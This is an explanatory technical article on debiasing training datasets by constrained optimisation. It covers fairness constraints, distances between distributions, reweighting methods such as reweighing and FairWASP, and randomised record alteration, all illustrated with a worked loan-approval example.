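# Debiasing a dataset by constrained optimisation: the choice of prior, distance and fairness constraints

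## A dataset as a distribution, and fairness as a constraint on it

Debiasing a dataset means correcting it before anyone trains a predictive model on it, so that the model does not reproduce the unequal treatment of groups found in the records. The groups are usually those that discrimination law protects, such as women or ethnic minorities, and the records come from areas like lending, hiring and criminal justice. One line of research treats debiasing as constrained optimisation. Researchers represent the dataset as a probability distribution, specify the conditions that a fair distribution must meet, and search for the distribution that meets them while staying as close as possible to the original. Papers define "fair", "close" and "the original" differently, and the result depends heavily on these definitions.

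### Why change the data and not the model

A model that learns from past decisions tends to reproduce any bias in them. Deleting the column for race or sex does not solve this, because other columns correlate with it. *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of redlining, in which American lenders denied mortgages in zip codes where mostly minorities lived, and so could discriminate by race without asking applicants their race. A model with access to zip codes can discriminate in the same way.

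Developers can correct for bias at three points. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the learning algorithm (typically by adding a fairness constraint or penalty), and post-processing corrects the outputs of a finished model. Calmon and colleagues chose pre-processing because the result does not depend on the learning algorithm, and because an organisation can build the correction into the way it releases data. Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023), in *FairWASP*, argue that the case is strongest where the people who keep a dataset are not the people who train on it. For example, a bank's data department that supplies a dozen teams can correct one file but cannot supervise a dozen training procedures. Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2020), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, add that their method needs the group label only in the training data, which helps where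 the label is missing when a decision is made or where the law forbids a model to use it.

The case for changing the data is weaker on accuracy. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, judge that in-processing generally gives the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, likely because it optimises for both at once, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains. Xiong and colleagues had earlier found that none of the three approaches was clearly best. Either way, the argument for changing the data depends more on who holds the data and who builds the model than on performance.

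Pre-processing also has a risk of its own, which is that altering the data can destroy legitimate patterns that a model needs, such as the link between steady income and repayment. Since any change may do some damage, there is good reason to pose the task as optimisation and look for the smallest change that achieves fairness. Xiong and colleagues complain that earlier methods for reweighting records gave no guarantee about how far the weights would shift the data as a whole.

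### A loan table and its distribution

Suppose a lender has 100 past applications, 60 from group A and 40 from group B. The lender approved 36 from A and 12 from B.

| | Approved | Refused | All | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 36 | 24 | 60 | 60% |
| Group B | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |
| Both groups | 48 | 52 | 100 | 48% |

A cell consists of all records with the same group and outcome, so this file has four cells. Dividing each count by 100 turns the table into a probability distribution, with shares of 0.36 and 0.24 for the approved and refused members of A, and 0.12 and 0.28 for those of B. This empirical distribution gives each cell its observed share of the dataset, so an applicant drawn at random from the file is an approved member of A with probability 0.36. Dividing discards only the size of the file, since a thousand applications in the same proportions would yield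 the same four numbers.

Researchers usually treat the dataset as a sample from an underlying distribution. Calmon and colleagues, for example, assume that the records are independent draws from a joint distribution of group, other attributes and outcome. Because that distribution is unknown, they use the empirical distribution in its place.

The domain is the set of all possible records, meaning every combination of attribute values, observed or not. The support of a distribution is the set of records to which it gives a probability above zero. In the loan table the two are the same, because there are only four possible records, one per cell, and all four occur. A real loan file would have many more columns, such as income or employment, so each cell would contain many possible records, and some of them would match no applicant.

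The number of possible records with no applicants grows quickly with the number of attributes. With d yes/no attributes, the domain has 2^d records, which is 1,024 for ten attributes, just over a million for twenty and about a trillion for forty. Each new yes/no question doubles the domain without adding any applicants. If the lender asked ten more, the domain would grow from 4 records to 4,096, and the 100 applicants could account for at most 100 of these, or under 2.5%. Numerical attributes such as income must first be divided into bands, and finer bands make the domain larger still.

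Two versions of the COMPAS dataset show how widely the size of the domain can vary. COMPAS contains records of American criminal defendants, including whether each one reoffended. In the small version that Celis and colleagues use, sex, race, degree of the charge and reoffending have two categories each, and age and number of prior offences have three each, so the domain has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 possible records. Calmon and colleagues had around 5,000 records for a version with the same categories, an average of about 35 for each possible record. Celis and colleagues also prepared a larger version with 19 attributes, whose domain has roughly 1.4 × 10^11 possible records. Even if 5,000 defendants all had different records, they would cover only about one in 28 million of these.

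At that scale the empirical distribution is zero almost everywhere, and its estimates for the rare combinations that do occur are unreliable. Calmon and colleagues advise merging categories when the domain is large and the sample is small. They also warn that having too few records of some kind of person makes it hard even to verify that discrimination is present.

### Measuring the gap between groups

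Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, requires the favourable outcome to be equally frequent in every group, so outcome and group must be statistically independent. The loan file doesn't meet this requirement, because its approval rates are 60% for one group and 30% for the other. Celis and colleagues measure disparities between groups with two ratios. The statistical rate is the lowest group's rate of the favourable outcome divided by the highest group's, here 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. The representation rate is the smallest group's share of the data divided by the largest group's, here 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. For both ratios, a value of 1 means parity.

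Correcting one ratio can leave the other unchanged. If 20 more people from group B applied and the lender approved six of them, B would have 60 applicants and 18 approvals. The representation rate would rise to 1, but the statistical rate would stay at 0.5. Real datasets often have low values for both. In Adult, a benchmark that records people's demographic attributes and whether their income exceeds $50,000, Celis and colleagues measured a representation rate of 0.49 between women and men and a statistical rate of 0.36. Decision trees they trained on the raw data made predictions that also had a statistical rate of 0.36.

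Few applications require exact parity. The best-known tolerance is the 80% rule from US employment law, which sets the threshold for the statistical rate at 0.8. A selection procedure that falls below it is suspected of disparate impact, meaning markedly worse results for one group regardless of intent. If group A's approval rate stayed at 60%, the loan file would need a rate of at least 48% in group B to pass. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination, plans to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines behind the rule. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final action for November 2026, though the agency had not issued the final rule when the article appeared. The 0.8 figure is still widely used as a mathematical threshold, including in areas like lending that the rule was not written for.

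This ratio depends on which outcome one counts. A lender that approved 96% of A and 80% of B would pass the 80% rule with a statistical rate of 0.83, but would refuse members of B five times as often as members of A. The result also depends on the formula. Calmon and colleagues compare each group's rate with a target, often the overall rate, and measure the gap as the absolute value of (group rate / target) − 1. For group B in the loan file, the gap is |30/48 − 1| = 0.375. Xiong and colleagues use either that ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger, so the gap for B becomes 48/30 − 1 = 0.6. With a tolerance of 0.5, the file would satisfy Calmon and colleagues' version of the requirement but violate Xiong and colleagues' version.

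Other well-known fairness criteria play little part at this stage. Equal opportunity, for instance, requires a model to recognise truly qualified people equally often in every group, which means comparing its predictions with true outcomes. A dataset with no model attached has no predictions, so Calmon and colleagues give such criteria less weight and concentrate on parity between groups. Parity is a blunt criterion because it ignores why the rates differ. Calmon and colleagues mention a refinement that compares groups only within segments of the population, such as people with the same education, but each segment must then be large enough to support a statistical conclusion.

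### The general problem

With these pieces in place, the task of debiasing fits on one line. In the form that Celis and colleagues give it:

minimise D(p, q) over all distributions p on the domain, subject to J(p) = 0.

Here the unknown p is the debiased distribution, and the prior q is the reference distribution to which p must stay close. D measures the distance between distributions, and J is a function that returns zero when p is fair. For the loan table, J(p) could be group A's approval rate minus group B's. On the empirical distribution J equals 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, so the unmodified table does not satisfy the constraint. If there are several fairness requirements, J returns several numbers, which must all be zero. A tolerance such as the 80% rule replaces the equation J(p) = 0 with an inequality.

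J alone leaves much of the distribution undetermined. A distribution over four cells has three free numbers, since the four shares must add up to 1, and parity removes one. The other two are the common approval rate and the split between the groups, and parity holds whatever their values. A table with 25 applicants in each cell is fair in this sense, because half of each group is approved. A table in which the lender refuses all 60 members of A and all 40 members of B is also fair. Neither looks like a sensible repair of the loan file, but both satisfy J.

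The prior and the distance narrow the choice among fair distributions. The prior, q, is the distribution we want to stay close to. The obvious candidate is the empirical distribution, but a biased dataset may not be the right starting point, and Celis and colleagues build a different prior. The distance determines how much each change counts, for example whether turning a refusal into an approval is a smaller or larger change than reducing the weight of group A. The solution is called the projection of q onto the allowed set, and it is the fair distribution nearest to q under the chosen distance. If q is already fair, the projection is q itself, whatever the distance.

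Most of the ethical choices are made in specifying J: which attributes define the groups, which outcome is favourable and how much inequality to tolerate. Calmon and colleagues say these choices should reflect the law where it is clear, and should otherwise involve domain experts and the people with a stake in the decisions. The choice of J also matters mathematically, because the problem is much easier to solve when the fairness requirement is linear in p.

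Recent papers use the same template with different components. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) applies it to boosting, a technique that trains a series of simple models and changes the weights of the training records between rounds. In each round, the method projects the new weights onto the set of weights that satisfy the fairness constraints up to a tolerance. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) contains a variant in which the cell shares stay fixed. The features follow a bell curve within each cell, and only the centres and widths of the curves may change.

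### Distances between distributions

Three distances recur in this literature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under one distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two. It is not symmetric, so there are two versions:

KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) )

The sums run over all records x in the domain, and terms whose first factor is zero count as zero. KL(p||q) is infinite if p gives positive probability to any record that has zero probability under q. Minimising KL(p||q) with the empirical distribution as prior therefore confines p to observed records. KL(q||p) is infinite if p gives zero probability to any record that has positive probability under q. Celis and colleagues put the new distribution first, whereas Calmon and colleagues put the original first in their COMPAS experiment.

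Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other, so it lies between 0 and 1. Every move counts equally, however different the two records are that the probability moves between.

The Wasserstein distance takes that difference into account. It requires a cost c(x, y) for moving a unit of probability from record x to record y, and equals the total cost of the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into the other:

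W(p, q) = min Σ c(x, y) π(x, y)

The minimum is over all transport plans π, where π(x, y) is the amount moved from x to y. The amounts leaving each x sum to q(x), and the amounts arriving at each y sum to p(y). If every move between different records has cost 1, W equals TV.

The two odd but fair tables from above show how far these measures can disagree. Take the loan file as the prior. For the Wasserstein distance, let a change of outcome cost 1 and a change of group cost 10, on the thought that a person's group is not the lender's to alter. With natural logarithms the distances are:

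| Distance from the loan file | 25 applicants in every cell | All applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| KL, new distribution first | 0.074 | 0.69 |
| KL, prior first | 0.065 | infinite |
| TV | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Wasserstein, with these costs | 1.04 | 0.48 |

Both versions of KL, and TV, place the evenly filled table much nearer to the file than the table that refuses everybody. The Wasserstein distance reverses the order. Filling the cells evenly means moving a tenth of all probability from group A to group B, which alone adds 1.0 to the distance, while refusing everybody changes only outcomes. Few people would call refusing everybody the gentler repair. The ranking follows from the transport costs, and whoever sets them is responsible for it.

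In principle, p could be any distribution on the domain, but published methods restrict it according to what they change. Xiong and colleagues leave every record unchanged and adjust only its weight. Calmon and colleagues alter the records at random, with probabilities chosen by the optimisation. Celis and colleagues learn a new distribution over the entire domain, which can produce records that were not in the original dataset.

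## First view: keep the records and change only their weights

A lender that only reweights its loan records doesn't have to record anything untrue about an applicant. Each record keeps its group, outcome and other attributes, and only its influence on training changes. This rules out many possible repairs but has legal and practical advantages.

### The case for leaving records alone

Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called massaging, which alters the records themselves. The lender changes one refusal in the disadvantaged group to an approval and one approval in the other group to a refusal, and repeats this until the approval rates match. The number of pairs needed is the gap in approval rates times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the size of the file. For the loan table this is 0.30 × 60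 × 40 / 100 = 7.2, which rounds up to 8, so the file would show 16 of the 100 applicants with an outcome they never received. Kamiran and Calders choose applicants whom a preliminary model places close to the borderline, but they still call massaging "rather intrusive".

Changing labels or features may also be unlawful. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, warn that one can interpret training on the changed data as training on falsified data, which the law may prohibit. Xiong and colleagues make a similar point about finance and healthcare, citing the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and the American rules on health information (HIPAA). They accept that an organisation could keep a separate, altered copy for training, but say this may be costly for large datasets.

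This argument is plausible but weakly supported. Neither paper cites a legal provision that forbids altered training data, and altering a copy that never feeds back into a customer's file is less clearly falsification than altering the file itself. Reweighting also raises a legal question, because the weights depend on the applicant's group.

Reweighting has practical advantages. The simplest weights require only the number of records in each cell, and AIF360, a toolkit of fairness methods, has a ready-made function for computing them. Many learning algorithms accept weights directly. For those that don't, Kamiran and Calders sample records from each cell with replacement until the cell reaches its weighted size.

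### Reweighing the loan table

Kamiran and Calders call their method reweighing. It gives each record the weight

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome).

The numerator is the share that the record's cell would have if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is the share it actually has. For the loan file the weights are:

| Cell | Records | Share if independent | Observed share | Weight | Weighted count |
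|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 36 | 0.288 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 28.8 |
| A, refused | 24 | 0.312 | 0.24 | 1.30 | 31.2 |
| B, approved | 12 | 0.192 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 19.2 |
| B, refused | 28 | 0.208 | 0.28 | 0.743 | 20.8 |

Both groups now have an approval rate of 48%. They still make up 60% and 40% of the file, and the overall approval rate is unchanged. Kamiran and Calders want to keep that rate because favourable outcomes are often limited, as when a bank can grant only so many loans.

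The weights can only change how much each applicant already in the file counts. If the lender had approved one member of B instead of twelve, that record would need a weight of 0.40 × 0.37 / 0.01 = 14.8, and anything unusual about that applicant would affect what a model learned about creditworthy members of B. If the lender had approved nobody from B, the formula would divide by zero, and no set of weights could give B a positive approval rate.

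### Why every record in a cell gets the same weight

The formula gives all twelve approved members of B a weight of 1.60, whatever their incomes or jobs. This uniformity is what makes reweighing optimal under KL divergence. Let P(c) and Q(c) be the total probability of cell c under the new distribution p and the prior q. Let p(x|c) and q(x|c) be the fraction of the cell's probability that falls on record x. The divergence then splits into a part between cells and a part within them:

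KL(p||q) = Σ P(c) log( P(c) / Q(c) ) + Σ P(c) KL( p(·|c) || q(·|c) )

Both sums run over the cells, and the first depends only on the cell totals. The second is an average of the KL divergences inside the cells. Since a KL divergence is never negative, this average is smallest when every divergence is zero. That happens when p(x|c) = q(x|c) in every cell, which means multiplying the weight of every record in a cell by the same factor, P(c)/Q(c). With the cell totals in the table above, this factor is Kamiran and Calders' weight.

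With natural logarithms, the reweighed loan file has a divergence of 0.0460 from the original. If the lender instead gave six of the approved members of B a weight of 2.2 and the other six a weight of 1.0, the twelve weights would still add up to 19.2 and parity would still hold, but the divergence would rise to 0.0598.

The argument starts from fixed cell totals. These totals follow from parity only if the lender also keeps the 60/40 split between groups and the overall approval rate of 48%. Parity alone allows other totals. The nearest parity table under KL(p||q) has about 61% of its weight in group A and an approval rate of 47.9%. Its divergence is 0.0458, and the simple formula's divergence is within half a percent of that minimum on this file.

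*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* proves more generally that, for any set of linear constraints, the KL projection multiplies the prior weight of record i by exp(−Σ λ_k g_k(i)), up to a common scaling. Here g_k(i) is the value that constraint k assigns to the record, and the λ_k are chosen so that the constraints hold. Two records with the same constraint values therefore get the same factor. If the constraints involve only group and outcome, there is one factor per cell.

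### What reweighing achieves in practice

The weights that stay closest to the original data are not necessarily the best for training. Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on the Census Income (Adult) dataset, with sex as the protected attribute. They trained on corrected data and measured results on untouched data. Reweighing reduced the gap between men and women and kept accuracy high, but massaging and preferential sampling gave better trade-offs.

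Like reweighing, preferential sampling leaves the content of every record unchanged and aims for the same cell totals, but it duplicates and deletes the records closest to the borderline, on the assumption that discrimination most likely decided those cases. With a decision tree, it cut the gap in predicted high incomes from 16.48 to 3.32 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Its KL divergence is higher than reweighing's because it treats records in the same cell differently, but it produced better models.

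Newer experiments also show modest results for plain reweighing. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* tests it as a baseline, using boosted one-split decision trees and averaging the results over ten random splits of the data. The gap below is the percentage-point difference between groups in how often the model recognises truly positive cases.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unweighted | Accuracy, reweighed | Gap, unweighted | Gap, reweighed |
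|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| German Credit (sex) | 74.5% | 74.9% | 9.7 | 5.7 |
| COMPAS (race) | 66.9% | 66.2% | 18.8 | 17.9 |

Reweighing barely reduces accuracy here, but it removes only part of the gap, and hardly any of it on COMPAS. German Credit has only 1,000 records, and its results vary so much between splits that the improvement there could be noise. The comparison also puts reweighing at some disadvantage, because the method targets statistical parity rather than this gap.

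### Weights that recover assumed true labels

Jiang and Nachum derive weights from a different starting point. They suppose that every applicant has an unbiased probability of approval, y_true, which nobody observes. The data contain decisions made with a biased probability, y_bias. They assume that y_true satisfies the fairness constraints exactly, and that y_bias is the closest possible function to y_true that has a certain amount of bias. They measure closeness by the average of KL(y_bias||y_true) over applicants. These assumptions describe a decision-maker who tries to be accurate but is prejudiced, perhaps unconsciously.

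Solving this minimisation gives an exponential relation between the two, which one can turn round to express the truth in terms of the data:

y_true(y|x) ∝ y_bias(y|x) × exp( Σ λ_k c_k(x, y) )

Here c_k(x, y) is the value that fairness constraint k assigns to outcome y for applicant x, and λ_k measures how strongly the bias acted. The training weight is the exponential factor, scaled so that the weights for approving and refusing the same applicant add up to 1. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted, biased data is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that the mix of applicants shifts somewhat.

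If the loan file had no other columns, their assumption would imply a true approval rate of 47.6% in both groups. The correction multiplies the odds of approval by 2.12 in group B and by 0.61 in group A. It also shifts the mix, lowering group B's share of the total weight from 40% to 37.5%. Kamiran and Calders' weights multiply the odds by nearly the same factors, 1.60/0.743 = 2.15 in group B and 0.80/1.30 = 0.62 in group A.

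Nobody knows the λ_k in advance, so the algorithm finds them by trial. It trains a model with equal weights, measures how far the predictions violate the constraints, adjusts the λ_k, recomputes the weights and trains again. This targets the model's fairness directly, but it makes the weights depend on the learning algorithm. That removes one advantage of pre-processing, because a bank's data department could no longer compute the weights once and give them to a dozen teams.

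Jiang and Nachum tested the method with logistic regression on five datasets and four fairness criteria. They compared it with one post-processing and one in-processing method. Their weights gave the smallest fairness violation in 15 of the 20 combinations, including all five tests of statistical parity. On Adult, the parity violation fell from 0.117 to 0.004 while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On Communities and Crime, a dataset of about 2,000 American communities, the violation fell from 0.421 to 0.011, but the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%.

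These error rates are measured against the observed labels, which the method assumes are biased, so they don't show whether it recovers the true labels. To test that, Jiang and Nachum used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". They then required the model to predict a 2 for 10% of images, the true rate. Its accuracy against the true labels was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% without correction, 94.1% for the in-processing method and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. This corruption violates their assumption, since no multiplying factor can turn a zero chance of being a 2 into a 20% chance. The method therefore seems to work even when its assumption is somewhat wrong, at least when it is given the correct rate.

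A lender has no such figure, and the result depends heavily on the assumption. The exponential formula implies that y_true is the KL projection of the observed labels onto the fair ones, with the applicants held fixed. Assuming that bias arose in this way therefore means assuming that the smallest correction is the true one. If repayment prospects really differ between the groups, perhaps because of unequal wealth, the method will still treat the whole difference in approvals as error. For statistical parity, the factor depends only on group, so every member of B gets the same correction to the odds of approval. If loan officers had discriminated only against applicants from one neighbourhood, the weights would correct too little there and too much elsewhere.

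### FairWASP: a separate weight for each record

FairWASP, the method of Xiong and colleagues, can give different weights to records in the same cell. The weights of the n records must be zero or more and add up to n; in the original file, every weight is 1. The method minimises the Wasserstein distance between the reweighted file and the original, subject to parity within a tolerance. To compute this distance in their experiments, they rescale the attributes to a common spread and measure how far weight moves between two records by the ordinary geometric distance between them.

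Xiong and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it limits how much averages can change. If a function's values at any two records differ by no more than the distance between those records, then its averages under two distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between them. This suggests, but doesn't guarantee, that models trained on nearby datasets will perform similarly.

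The constraints require the approval rate in each group to be close to the overall rate in the original file. With a tolerance of 0.05, group B's approvals must make up between 48%/1.05 = 45.7% and 48% × 1.05 = 50.4% of group B's weight. A rate is a ratio of weights, so these constraints are not linear in the weights, but multiplying both sides by the group's total weight makes them linear. Each combination of outcome and group has two inequalities, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 for the loan file. With only two outcomes, half of them are redundant because the approval rate determines the refusal rate.

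The transport plan in the Wasserstein distance has one variable for every pair of origin and destination, so a dataset of n records needs n² variables. That is 10,000 for the loan file and about 2.4 billion for the 48,842 records of Adult. General-purpose solvers struggle with problems of this size.

**The dual.** Xiong and colleagues therefore solve an equivalent problem, the dual, whose unknowns are multipliers, at most one per fairness constraint. Once the multipliers are fixed, the program can decide where each record's weight goes without considering the other records. The weight goes to the destination that minimises the transport cost minus an adjustment for helping to satisfy the constraints. This adjustment depends only on the destination's cell, so the best destination must be the nearest record in one of the cells. In the loan file, each record has only four candidates, including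 itself. After finding these candidates in a single pass, the program can test any set of multipliers quickly.

A cutting plane method minimises the dual objective, which is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the constraints' multipliers. It starts with a region that contains the lowest point and computes the slope at a trial point inside. The lowest point cannot lie on the uphill side, so the method cuts that side away. It repeats this with a new trial point in the remaining region until the solution is provably close to optimal.

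The solution gives every record a whole-number weight, because each record sends its entire unit of weight to a single destination and a record's final weight is the number of units it receives. A weight of 0 deletes the row, and a weight of 2 duplicates it. Any learner can train on the resulting file, which avoids the random noise of sampling rows in proportion to fractional weights. However, a duplicated row describes an application that nobody made, which fits poorly with the legal argument for leaving records alone.

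The proof that whole numbers are optimal assumes that no record has two equally good destinations when the constraints' multipliers take their optimal values. Those values tend to create such ties, although Xiong and colleagues argue that ties almost never occur. In the loan file, for example, if the tolerance is 0.05 and moving weight between groups is too large a change to be worthwhile, group A's approvals may add up to at most 0.504 × 60 = 30.24, so 5.76 of its 36 approvals must become refusals. The five records with the shortest distance to move are moved whole and the sixth in part, which is optimal only if moving the sixth and leaving it are equally good. Moving all of the sixth record changes the data slightly more than the optimum does, and leaving it in place slightly exceeds the tolerance. The error is around one record per constraint, which hardly matters in a file of thousands,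 and Xiong and colleagues measured small violations of the tolerance in their solutions.

FairWASP also has a variant, FairWASP-PW, which compares the groups with each other and lets the common approval rate move. It searches over possible common rates and runs the same solver for each. With the same transport costs as before (1 for changing an outcome, 10 for changing a group), bringing both groups in the loan file to exactly 48% moves 14.4 units of weight. Raising group B to group A's 60% moves only 12, so the variant would select 60%, which gives a higher overall approval rate.

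### How FairWASP performs

Xiong and colleagues first compared FairWASP's speed on synthetic data with that of two leading commercial solvers, Gurobi and Mosek. The files ranged from 100 to 12,800 records, and each program could use one processor thread for up to an hour. FairWASP finished every problem within 5 seconds. The commercial solvers ran out of time on files of more than 10,000 records, even when fractional weights were allowed, and with whole-number weights they ran out of time at every size. They were set to find more precise solutions, but Xiong and colleagues say the solvers would still have been much slower at a lower precision. Solvers have improved since 2023, and Vidal and Ferry point to the growing use of graphics processors for linear programs. Better solvers would narrow the gap, but they would still have to handle n² variables unless they also used the dual.

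The experiments on accuracy and fairness used four real datasets: Adult, Communities and Crime, German Credit, and a survey of drug use among 1,885 people. They trained a small neural network on each corrected dataset, over ten random splits. The baselines were the uncorrected data, Kamiran and Calders' reweighing, two methods that transform the attributes and, on Adult only, Calmon and colleagues' method, which needs coarsely grouped data. FairWASP and its variant usually gave one of the best combinations of parity and predictive performance, and clearly improved on the uncorrected data. The German Credit results are hard to interpret because in some runs the network gave every applicant the same prediction, which satisfies parity perfectly but is useless.

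Newer work on reweighting still uses linear programming. *IFFair* (2025) presents a method that estimates how each record influences the fairness of the trained model, then solves for weights that reduce the disparity while limiting the loss of performance. The method can give all the records it identifies as biased the same weight, or give each its own, which is more precise but adds a variable for every such record.

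### Reweighting image and text data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied constrained reweighting at a much larger scale in *CLIP the Bias*. They reweighted pairs of images and captions from the web, which developers use to train models like CLIP to match pictures with text. These models pick up stereotypes, such as an association between men and tools. The weights had to satisfy two kinds of linear constraint, each within a tolerance. Perceived men and women had to appear in chosen proportions, and perceived gender had to be uncorrelated with each occupation on a list.

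With so much data, even an ordinary linear program takes too much computation to solve. The algorithm instead updates a small set of variables after each example, and penalises the squared difference between each weight and the average weight. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the probability of keeping that example. Sampling this way kept about 90% of the data.

Most of the experiments used CLIP, and balancing made those models less biased. A follow-up test, on more carefully filtered data, used SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, trained on 10 billion examples with and without balancing. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed the model one image of a man and one of a woman, had it choose which person had a given occupation, such as nurse, and measured how much more often it chose one gender. Balancing reduced the largest gap across occupations from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one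 collection of images, from 38.2 to 33.7 on a second and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a third. Balancing did not hurt performance, and accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, rose from 77.0% to 77.5%. In the CLIP experiments, which used less carefully filtered data, balancing had improved classification but made the models worse at finding the right caption for an image, because it removed many pictures of people.

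Adding constraints did not always help. A model might still link pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and machines are associated with men in other images. The researchers therefore also tried to remove correlations between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. This made the CLIP models less likely to predict that an unrelated image showed a man, but it weakened the correction for occupations, probably because the weights could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

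A more general doubt is whether weights matter for very large models. A model that fits every training example perfectly has no errors left to weigh against each other, so it may end up the same whatever the weights are. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reply that models trained on billions of examples process each one only a few times and never fit them all perfectly. Their results support this, but they still call balancing "insufficient" by itself and recommend combining it with corrections during or after training.

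## Second view: alter records by an optimised random rule

Reweighting cannot repair an empty cell, so a lender that had refused every applicant from group B would have to change some of the recorded refusals. Massaging does this for a fixed number of borderline applicants. Calmon and colleagues instead change records at random, choosing the probabilities by optimisation. They described the method in an April 2017 preprint and in *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, the version for that year's NIPS (now NeurIPS), a machine learning conference.

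### A rule made of probabilities

The optimisation solves for a rule that takes a record's group, features and outcome, and randomly draws new features and a new outcome, leaving the group unchanged. Features are all the columns other than group and outcome. The rule is a conditional distribution p(x̂, ŷ | d, x, y), where d is the group, x the features and y the outcome, and hats mark new values.

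The loan table has no features, so a rule for it consists of four probabilities of changing the outcome, one for each cell. Suppose the lender changes each approval in group A to a refusal with probability 20%, changes each refusal in group B to an approval with probability 25.7%, and leaves the other two cells alone. On average, 7.2 outcomes change in each group, which produces the same cell totals as reweighing. Unlike reweighing, the rule records an outcome they did not receive for about 14 of the 100 applicants.

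Because the rule is random, it achieves parity only on average. In a file this small, the gap between the two approval rates after a single run would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. With 100,000 applications in the same proportions, the standard deviation would be about 0.2 points. Two runs also produce different files, so the AIF360 implementation lets the user fix the random seed to make the result repeatable.

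### The optimisation problem

Calmon and colleagues choose the rule by solving this problem:

minimise Δ( p(x̂, ŷ), p(x, y) )

subject to, for every pair of groups d₁ and d₂ and each outcome y,

| P(ŷ = y | d₁) / P(ŷ = y | d₂) − 1 | ≤ ε

and, for every kind of record (d, x, y),

E[ δ( (x, y), (x̂, ŷ) ) | d, x, y ] ≤ c.

The objective Δ is a distance between the old and new distributions of features and outcomes. A small value should mean that a model trained on the new data resembles one trained on the old, such as a bank's existing policy for approving loans. Δ does not depend on group, so the rule can move approvals from one group to the other without changing Δ, as long as the overall distribution of features and outcomes stays the same.

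The first constraint limits the gap between groups. An ε of 0.25 corresponds to the 80% rule, except that it applies to refusals as well as approvals. If there are several protected attributes, the groups are all their combinations, such as black women or white men. Treating race and sex separately would be less strict and closer to how the law usually works. Calmon and colleagues also allow the version that compares each group with a target rate, which needs fewer constraints when there are many groups. However, someone has to choose the target, and Calmon and colleagues concede that using the original overall rate may perpetuate bias.

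The second constraint limits changes to individual records. The function δ assigns a penalty to each possible change, with zero for no change, and the expected penalty for each kind of record must not exceed a cap c, which can differ between kinds of record. If δ equals 1 for undesirable changes and 0 for all others, c is the highest permitted probability of an undesirable change.

In a similar, earlier problem from privacy research, *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012) looks for a random mapping that discloses as little as possible about someone's private data while keeping the expected distortion below a limit. That limit applies to the population average, which would be too weak here. If altering a record has a penalty of 1, an average cap of 0.01 would let the rule alter every record of a kind that makes up 1% of the file. Calmon and colleagues therefore apply the cap to each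 kind of record separately.

### Why the distortion cap is essential

Without the cap, the problem has a perfect but useless solution. The rule could replace each person's features and outcome with a random draw from the whole population. The distribution of features and outcomes would stay the same, so Δ would be zero. Parity would also hold exactly, because the new outcomes would be independent of group.

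In the loan file, this amounts to a lottery that gives every applicant a 48% chance of approval, whatever the lender originally decided. On average, it would change about 50 of the 100 outcomes, while the earlier rule changes about 14. Both rules have a Δ of zero because they keep the overall approval rate at 48%, and only the distortion cap distinguishes them. If changing an outcome has a penalty of 1, the lottery gives every approved applicant an expected penalty of 0.52, so any cap below that rules it out.

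A cap that is too low makes parity impossible. The table gives the closest approval rates a rule can achieve in the loan file under different caps, again with a penalty of 1 for changing an outcome.

| Cap c | Group A | Group B | TV between old and new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 54% | 37% | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 48% | 44% | 0.016 |
| 0.231 | 46.2% | 46.2% | 0.018 |
| 0.257 | 48% | 48% | 0 |

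Exact parity first becomes possible at a cap of about 0.231, but only if the overall approval rate falls slightly. At a cap of 0.257, the approval rate can stay at 48%.

The penalties matter as much as the cap. If the lender forbids turning approvals into refusals, group A stays at 60% and parity requires B to reach 60% too. The rule must then approve 12 of B's 28 refused applicants on average, so the cap must be at least 0.43. The overall approval rate rises to 60%, and the TV distance from the original distribution is 0.12.

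### When the problem is convex

Allowing random rules makes the problem much easier to solve. A fixed rule must either change a record or leave it alone, so finding the best one means searching a huge number of combinations. A random rule's probabilities can vary smoothly, and the new distribution and each group's new outcome rates are linear functions of them. The expected penalty is also linear in these probabilities, whatever δ is.

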